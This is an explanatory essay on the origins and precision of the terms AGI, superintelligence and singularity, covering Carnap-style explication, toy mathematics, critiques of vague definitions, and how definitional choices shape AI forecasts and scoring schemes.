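# Precise definitions of artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the singularity

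## What do AGI, superintelligence and singularity mean, and what would a precise definition need?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. The singularity is, loosely, the runaway technological change that such machines might cause. None of these began as a technical term with a test for when it applies. Most of the vocabulary comes from a statistician's speculative essay, a science-fiction writer's lecture and two editors' search for a book title. Researchers have since proposed exact definitions to replace the loose ones, and judging them requires knowing what the terms were originally for.

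### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current word for it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition in an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could therefore design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition implies only that the machine would design machines better than people do. The argument also needs assumptions about whether each new machine improves on its designer, and by how much.

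The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual sense. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The later definition makes the comparison with "humans" rather than "the best human brains". Whether that is a lower standard depends on which humans Bostrom meant.

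"Singularity" goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann, as his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled, spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, people closely joined to computers, or biology. He called this event a singularity because forecasting breaks down at that point, when the old models "must be discarded and a new reality rules". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, in a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life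 irreversibly, which does not require any machine to surpass humans.

Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The working title, *Real AI*, seemed bound to cause controversy, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The word "general" distinguished it from narrow AI, meaning programs that do one kind of job. An existing label, "strong AI", implied that all other AI was weak, which Goertzel thought needlessly dismissive of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also had a separate meaning in philosophy, concerning whether machines have minds.

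Mark Gubrud had used the phrase five years earlier, though Goertzel learned of this only later. Gubrud was worried about automated war, which influenced his definition in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). It covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious. The definition combines a condition on hardware with a condition on usefulness, and a system could easily meet one without the other.

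### Vague, ambiguous, or moving

Goertzel acknowledged two defects in the new name "artificial general intelligence". He wrote that no real system is totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. Such problems are of different kinds and need different solutions, though people tend to call them all vagueness.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. In 1998 Bostrom considered whether the scientific community is already a superintelligence, since it can do things that no individual can. He ruled it out because it is not an intellect and because it does worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. A machine that is plainly a single intellect and beats the best people in 95 fields out of 100, but has poor social skills, is harder to classify. His definition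 gives no percentage or list of fields for "practically every field" and no unit for "much smarter", so someone could know everything about this machine and still not know whether to call it superintelligent. A precise definition would need to set a threshold and justify it.

A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings, each of which may be precise. "Singularity" is the clearest example. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the talk about it into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which LessWrong, a discussion site, pairs with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, and mathematicians had long used it to mean, roughly, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. In its strong form, the accelerating-change view holds that technology is predictable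 because it follows smooth, typically exponential curves, while the event-horizon view holds that prediction fails. Two people can therefore both say they believe in the singularity and hold contradictory opinions about whether anyone can forecast it. A sharper boundary for the term would not remove this ambiguity, so they have to say which meaning they intend.

A definition that avoids both faults can still change in meaning if it compares machines with people, because what people can do changes. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Suppose a machine scores 150 on some test, the best unaided person scores 140, and the best person with a workstation scores 160. Whether the machine is above the human level depends on whether the workstation counts as part of the human, and next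 year's workstation will change the aided score even if the machine stays the same. Good's phrase "any man however clever" also leaves open whether the man has a computer, and Good expected people and computers working closely together to do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. A definition that compares machines with people therefore has to specify the people, their tools and the year.

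### Explication

Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Scoring that forecast requires deciding what would count, and studying how people use the word "intelligence" will not settle this, because that usage is the source of the ambiguity.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a procedure for this situation called explication, which he defined in 1950 as the "transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). Brun (2016) describes it as re-engineering a concept to advance a theory, and mentions the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs, who turned "hard" into a ranking in which a mineral is harder than any other it can scratch. Because an explication proposes a new meaning rather than reporting an existing one, it is judged by how well it does its job, not by whether it is true.

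Alan Turing did something very similar in the same year, without Carnap's vocabulary. He thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by taking a Gallup poll of how people commonly use the words. He replaced the question with a closely related one in less ambiguous words, about how well a machine would do in an imitation game.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains the purpose of Carnap's four tests for a good explication. Similarity keeps the new concept close to the old one, while exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity are meant to make it an improvement.

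**Similarity** requires that the new concept can replace the old one where the old one mattered, though the two may disagree on some cases. The zoologist's "fish", for example, excludes whales, which everyday speech once included, and people now accept the change. For superintelligence, a reasonable minimum is that the definition should exclude a pocket calculator and include a machine that outdoes every scientist at everything. Less obviously, the definition should also give some reason to expect skill at designing machines. Good inferred superiority at design from general intellectual superiority, and that feature made people care about the word.

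**Exactness** means explicit rules for applying the concept, which need not involve numbers. Mohs's scale ranks minerals by hardness but does not measure how much harder one is than another. Carnap warned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical replacement, and that a ranking or a yes-or-no classification could be more useful for them. Intelligence may well be one of those concepts, so a proposal to give it a single score needs a justification that a ranking does not.

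**Fruitfulness** is how much a concept helps people state general laws or prove theorems. Temperature is a more fruitful concept than warmth because physicists can use it to write gas laws. A definition of any of the three AI terms would be fruitful if it let people prove a theorem about every system that meets it, or predict what such a system will do in a way they couldn't from the informal word.

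**Simplicity** comes last, and Carnap used it only to choose between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

Measurability is not on the list, but it matters for AI because an exact definition can assign each machine a number that nobody can work out. Such a definition may still support theorems, but nobody can use it to tell whether a particular machine qualifies, so the failure is most naturally counted against its fruitfulness. Operational definitions, which fix a term by a procedure for measuring it, are measurable by construction but tend to fall short on similarity to the original concept. Good saw this problem in chess. A machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which Good called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be worthless and the score would again reflect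 skill at chess.

### Four pieces of mathematics

The exact proposals rest on a small stock of technical ideas, and toy examples are enough to convey them.

**Agent, environment and reward.** An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's score is its expected total reward. For example, an agent might get ten pulls on a gambling machine with two levers, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. There are two possible environments, depending on which lever is better. The table gives the scores of three agents. One of them, the learner, pulls each lever once and then stays with the one that paid, tossing a coin to choose if both or neither did.

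| Agent | Lever A is good | Lever B is good | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pulls A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Pulls at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Learner | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The learner settles on the good lever with probability 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, so its expected score is 1.1 from the two trial pulls and 0.675 from each of the other eight. It never gets the top score of 8, but it has the best average, which is roughly the intuition behind calling an agent general. This result depends on the weights, though. If lever A is the good one nine times in ten, the agent that always pulls A learns nothing but averages 7.5, which is higher than the learner's average.

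**Turing machine, program length and Kolmogorov complexity.** A Turing machine is an idealised computer: a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other when it receives a description of it, so one machine is enough to run every program. Fix such a machine *U*, the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x*:

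*K*(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. The Python program `print("0"*10**6)` produces it and is only 16 characters, or 128 bits, long. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of a million bits. Fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*) programs are shorter than *n*−*k* bits, while there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so fewer than one string in 2^*k* has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself, or fewer than one in a million when *k* = 20.

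Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity *K* by up to a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for very long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. No program can compute *K* for every string. Finding a short program that prints a string proves that its complexity is no higher than the program's length, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. For example, a million binary digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program prints them.

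**Entropy, in bits and nats.** The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log *p*. Good's 1965 essay uses this quantity, with base-2 logarithms, to measure the information in a statement, so a statement that seemed to have a 1 in 8 chance of being true carries 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. It is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, or 0.33 nats, because most tosses go as expected. Entropy is easy to confuse with Kolmogorov complexity because both are measured in bits, but entropy is a property of a source with known probabilities, and complexity is a property of one particular string. If a fair coin happened to land tails a million times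 in a row, the record would have tiny complexity, but the coin's entropy would still be 1 bit per toss.

**State, trajectory and attractor.** The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the system's rule of change, determines what it does next. A trajectory is the path the state follows over time. An attractor is a set of states that trajectories approach from many different starting points, and those starting points make up its basin of attraction. Let the state be a single number *x* that changes at the rate *x* − *x*³. At *x* = 0.5 the rate is +0.375, so *x* rises; at *x* = 1.5 it is −1.875, so *x* falls. Every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start to −1, so 1 and −1 are the attractors. At exactly 0, *x* doesn't change, but a nudge of a millionth in either direction determines which attractor it approaches. In an 1873 essay that Transpolitica discusses,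 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called such places "singular points", another sense of "singularity", and gave the example of a rock balanced on a mountainside.

Gubrud borrowed this picture in 1997. He wrote that if a technological singularity lies ahead, one can argue that humanity is already in its basin of attraction, and perhaps has been since technology began. This remains a metaphor because Gubrud did not say which numbers make up the state or what rule changes them.

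## Are the terms too vague, and does that distort forecasts?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can refute a claim like that without first supplying a definition, which the person who made the claim can always reject. Critics have made several different complaints about the vocabulary over the years, and their arguments vary a lot in quality.

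### Too many definitions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most common complaint in an August 2022 tweet, reproduced on the blog New Savanna. He wrote that discussions about AGI "tend to be pointless" because nobody has a precise definition and most people have radically different ones. He thought the term worked more like a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to.

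Clark's tweet conflates vagueness with ambiguity, and ambiguity is easier to demonstrate. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collected rival definitions for a 2026 essay. OpenAI alone has used two: systems "generally smarter than humans", and systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet asks for efficient learning of skills outside the training data. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". A machine could do most paid work without having worries, so these are different ideas rather than vague versions of the same one.

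Clark's premises support asking people to define their terms, but they don't show that discussion is pointless. Two people with different definitions talk past each other only if they don't state those definitions.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly in ways that suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. The profit-based definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on fits the charge about money. But a self-serving definition can be exact, as a profit figure is, so their complaint is about who picks the definition rather than how vague it is.

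Definitions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), says that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Forecasts made in 2005 and 2025 may therefore give dates for machines with different abilities.

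The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in the same article, rejects the concept itself: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that mental abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, plan badly partly because they learn fast and flexibly. If she is right, a more precise definition would still describe something that doesn't exist. But her example shows a trade-off within one developing brain, and a machine might avoid it by running a fast learner and a careful planner side by side. The definitions that matter most in forecasting also require only breadth of performance, whether or not a single faculty produces it.

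### A concept that worked from far away

Toner's argument is more careful because she first concedes that fuzzy concepts, such as love, justice and freedom, are often useful. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. In the early 2000s, when AI systems read zip codes or detected card fraud, they were so far from every part of the cloud that a vague term was good enough. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others, so the vague term no longer indicates a clear direction.

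She adds that the problem is worse because AI progress is jagged, meaning that machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Suppose, for example, that there are four tasks, human level is 100 points on each, and a machine gains 10 points a year on all of them. If it scores 80 on every task today, it will match people at "most tasks" and at "every task" in the same year, two years from now. If it scores 140, 110, 100 and 40, it already matches people at most tasks but will take six more years to match them at every task, so the choice of definition changes the forecast by six years.

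Toner concludes that the word "AGI" now misleads people, because serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others said it was at least a decade away. Her evidence supports that conclusion fairly well, though researchers at Google DeepMind would rather keep the word and use deliberately coarse thresholds.

She suggests naming the milestone that is supposed to change everything and explaining why it would. Two of her replacements are reasonably clear: fully automated AI research, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips. Two others, "as adaptable as humans" and "conscious", are also vague. She would keep "superintelligence" for now because the idea is still conceptually far enough away for a rough term to be helpful. By her own reasoning, that justification will stop holding as machines get closer.

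### Is "intelligence" a technical term?

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams argues that nothing in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that lets anyone prove theorems about it, put bounds on it or test for it. AGI and ASI sound technical because they are abbreviations, but they have the same problem. He thinks attempts to define intelligence have failed because people stop calling a process intelligent once they understand it, as happened with compilers and heuristic search, which both used to count as AI.

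He concludes from this that fears of AI ending human life are, at best, not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures such as halting research, and that a probability of doom is "a type error, not a number".

The premise that no exact concept of intelligence exists is a little too strong. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more, and people have proved theorems about that quantity. Adams could fairly argue that this isn't what anyone means by intelligence, but that objection is about how well the definition matches the usual meaning, not whether an exact concept exists.

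The step to the type error fails because forecasters only have to describe the event they are putting a probability on, and that description needn't contain every word used to explain how the event might happen. One of the vivid, concrete milestones Toner suggests is "all the humans are dead", which has no seriously vague terms. An estimate of its probability may be badly founded, even worthless, but it is still a number. Adams himself uses "smarter" in its ordinary sense when he says Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate he is disagreeing with, is "a lot smarter and more prescient than almost all of us", and readers learn something from that without a theorem.

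Adams is still right that arguments like Good's for an intelligence explosion are not proofs and shouldn't be given the authority of mathematics. Good's argument depends on how much each machine improves on its designer, and nobody can derive the size of those improvements without a measure of "better".

### Hardness as a substitute

Adams proposes arguing about hardness instead. Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and NP-complete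 if it is also in NP.

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies them all. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the list, but 50 variables have 2^50 possible settings, about a thousand trillion. Adams describes NP-complete problems roughly as ones whose answers are easy to check but which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. His description leaves out the link between these problems. Factoring large numbers also fits it, but nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard.

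He argues that any machine, however clever, would face such problems, just as people do. Engineers could also use them to build barriers, as cryptographers do. He admits that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but says that all serious people studying the question believe it.

If P ≠ NP, these problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but that alone would not rule out an algorithm for 3-SAT that needs 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables. With 100 variables, such an algorithm would need about a thousand steps, compared with 2^100 for trying every setting. With 10,000 variables, it would need 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, while an algorithm needing *n*³ steps would finish in 17 minutes. So even if the conjecture is true, a cleverer solver could still do better on moderate-sized problems,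 although large ones may remain beyond any possible machine.

Adams also overstates the case by describing hardness as a matter of "settled theorems". Many of these theorems have the form "if P ≠ NP, this problem has no fast algorithm", and P ≠ NP is an unproven conjecture. Much of the evidence for it is that capable people have looked for a fast algorithm for decades and haven't found one. This weakens an argument about what any intelligence could do, because a machine might find an algorithm that people had missed.

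Even a proof of P ≠ NP would constrain a machine less than Adams suggests, because NP-hardness describes only a problem's worst cases. One of his examples, packing a bag for maximum value under a weight limit, is NP-hard, and 100 items can be combined in 2^100 ways. But if the weights are whole kilograms and the limit is 1,000 kg, a program can consider the items one at a time and keep a table of the best value for each limit up to 1,000 kg. It finds the exact optimum with about 100,000 table entries. The problem gets hard when the numbers are huge and irregular. Barriers like those in cryptography need problems that are hard on nearly every randomly generated case, and P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that any exist.

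People fear that a superintelligent machine might plan or persuade better than they do. Computational hardness can't show which of two solvers is better, because it is a property of problems and limits every solver equally. People already design weapons and deceive each other without solving large worst-case instances of 3-SAT, and nobody has shown that doing these things better would require solving them. By Carnap's tests, hardness is exact and very fruitful, but it isn't similar enough to intelligence to replace that concept.

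### What definitions do to forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April review for the RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions in use. Four compare machines with people: one on most economically valuable work, one on most professions, one with the best experts on virtually all cognitive tasks, and one with a well-educated adult across mental abilities. Three are based on a particular ability: pursuing goals independently, automating nearly all AI research, or doing novel science at expert level. The eighth, transformative AI, requires a change in society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

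The review also separates three dates that forecasters treat as one: when a capability first exists, when products widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. Productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to electrify. Software spreads faster, so the lag may be shorter for AI. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

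Policy advice also seems to vary with the definition. In 2024 wargames, participants' recommendations differed greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Because both factors varied, the exercises don't show how much of the difference was due to the definition.

The October 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the usual example of how wording affects forecasts. Its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern in the answers is still instructive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full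 automation of labour. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2023 dates are the years when the average of the respondents' forecast curves reached 50%, so it isn't quite right to call them medians, as people often do. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves.

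An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that the occupation group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

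The gap comes from respondents' unstable judgements rather than from vagueness, since the two definitions are about equally precise. The same survey has even clearer evidence of this instability. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years. The first format put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, so improving it would not remove that difference.

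The abbreviation HLMI has also caused confusion because surveys have defined it differently. Sarma and colleagues define it in one chapter as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", the wording of an earlier survey. In the next chapter they apply that definition to the results of Grace and colleagues, who had asked about every task. They therefore present the forecast date for a hard target as the date for a much easier one.

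### Forecasts made in 2026

Recent forecasts name very different targets. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. The AI Futures Project predicts the Automated Coder, an AI so valuable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give separate dates, assuming that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an expert panel called LEAP. According to Lee, LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost.

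| Forecaster | Target | Central estimate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of AI Report, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Lee |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Brendan Halstead, August | Automated Coder | January 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Eli Lifland, August | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
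| Metaculus forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, an easier target than many definitions | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP experts, April to May | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Someone could accept both Kokotajlo's date and the LEAP date, because an AI that replaces programmers might still be poor at law or medicine, and half of a panel might take years to agree about a machine that already existed. The 23-year gap between the top and bottom rows therefore can't be read entirely as disagreement. Nobody can say how much of it is disagreement, because the top row has no definition to compare with the bottom one.

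The three Automated Coder forecasts reflect a disagreement about facts, since they share a definition and a model but have medians 26 months apart. The dates by which the forecasters are 90% confident of arrival differ even more, with Kokotajlo's at April 2030 and Lifland's at October 2070. Kokotajlo has also changed his own forecast for the same target. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, largely because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

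A simple model from the August update lets us compare the two kinds of disagreement. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that *u* is 2 now, that *u* − 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to *u* = 20. Reaching *u* = 20 therefore takes 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time to another figure the authors mention gives the following results.

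| Change | Wait in months |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs *u* = 32 | 25 |
| *u* − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| *u* is 4 now, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey | 13 |
| *u* is 1.04 now, the low end of a study by the evaluator METR | 44 |

Raising the threshold by more than half delays the forecast date by less than four months, because the quantity being measured is growing exponentially. The factual dispute about how much AI helps programmers today shifts the date by about two and a half years. So when people agree on what to measure, a vague threshold distorts a forecast only slightly. The distortion is greater when they measure different things that don't rise together, as with the jagged machine that passed "most tasks" six years before "every task".

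Some disagreements are about what the evidence means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a person may expect rapid gains on benchmarks, standard tests for AI, and still expect HLMI to take decades. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for multi-decade timelines, differ largely in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, so they could still disagree even if they accepted the same definitions and test scores.

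Forecasters can at least learn from mistakes about facts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated it. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions every year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its previous ten. Before the report can grade "AGI 2027" in October 2027, someone will have to decide what the phrase meant.

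## How precise are definitions that compare machines with people?

Someone defining "AGI" will probably start with people, because human minds are the only general intelligence anyone has studied. Some of the more careful proposals adapt human psychological tests for machines, some rank machines among the people who do a task, and some focus on paid work.

### Ten test scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, in which psychologists classify human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The definition has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a machine with all 100 points is an AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller parts; long-term memory storage,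 for example, has 4 points for associations (such as the name of a person met yesterday), 3 for the gist of stories and films, and 3 for exact recall of things like a grocery list.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
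| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists only these two models, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

The totals look more exact than they are. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give a few examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it makes GPT-5's score of 57% partly a matter of judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for assessing claims about AGI, gives such definitions only partial marks for stability. Outside psychologists fixed the list of abilities, but the definitions'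 proponents choose the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines. Leaving out speed, for instance, would raise GPT-5's score to 60%.

It's also doubtful that the standard is a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% means mastery of everything they test and that a college degree isn't enough, so most graduates would presumably fall short.

### When a total hides a zero

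Suppose system A scores 10 out of 10 on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, while system B scores 9 out of 10 on all ten. Both total 90. In an office job, B would be slightly below the standard at everything, while A would be unable to remember new information, such as its colleagues' names, from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example as a warning, and recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

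Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more: *p* = 0 stands for the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's measure is the average of *M*ₚ as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

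| Method | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 25% | 90% |
| Harmonic mean | almost 0% | 90% |
| Fourati's measure | 38% | 90% |

On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (Fourati's figure for the total) to 24%.

The 25% in the table is odd, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, and a floor of one millionth of full marks reproduces the published figures. With a floor of one hundredth, system A's geometric mean would be 63%. The scores of the systems that the method is meant to catch therefore depend heavily on a constant that nobody has measured. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are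 not directly comparable.

The choice of average doesn't affect the definition itself, since a score of 100% requires full marks in every area under all of them. But scores below 100% can mislead people who use them to judge how close a system is to meeting the definition. GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in about two years, and a forecaster who extended that trend would predict a score of 100% around 2028. None of the 30 points came from memory storage, however, so the trend is no evidence that anyone will have solved that problem by then.

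A more serious weakness is that a score on a human test may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday's lesson, so a few tests reveal a lot about the person. GPT-5 has 10 points for mathematics and none for memory storage. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a human's score on an exam can't necessarily do what that human could do. The definition therefore keeps the psychologists' list of abilities, but a few scores reveal much less about a machine than about a person. The profile still supports modest predictions, such as that GPT-5 would struggle in a job where it had to learn for weeks.

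Even that prediction depends on what counts as part of the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide poor memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the whole system with its built-in tools, and giving the same tools to the people it is compared with. A model that keeps a file of notes could fail a memory test under the first approach and pass it under the second.

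The definition has not settled arguments in practice either. When Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he argued from a different list of ten requirements, which he had drawn up for a bet.

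### Rank among people

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed levels of AGI based on percentiles. An Emerging system performs at roughly the level of an unskilled person. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one, and the general version of Superhuman is ASI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of their paper still placed AI below Competent AGI.

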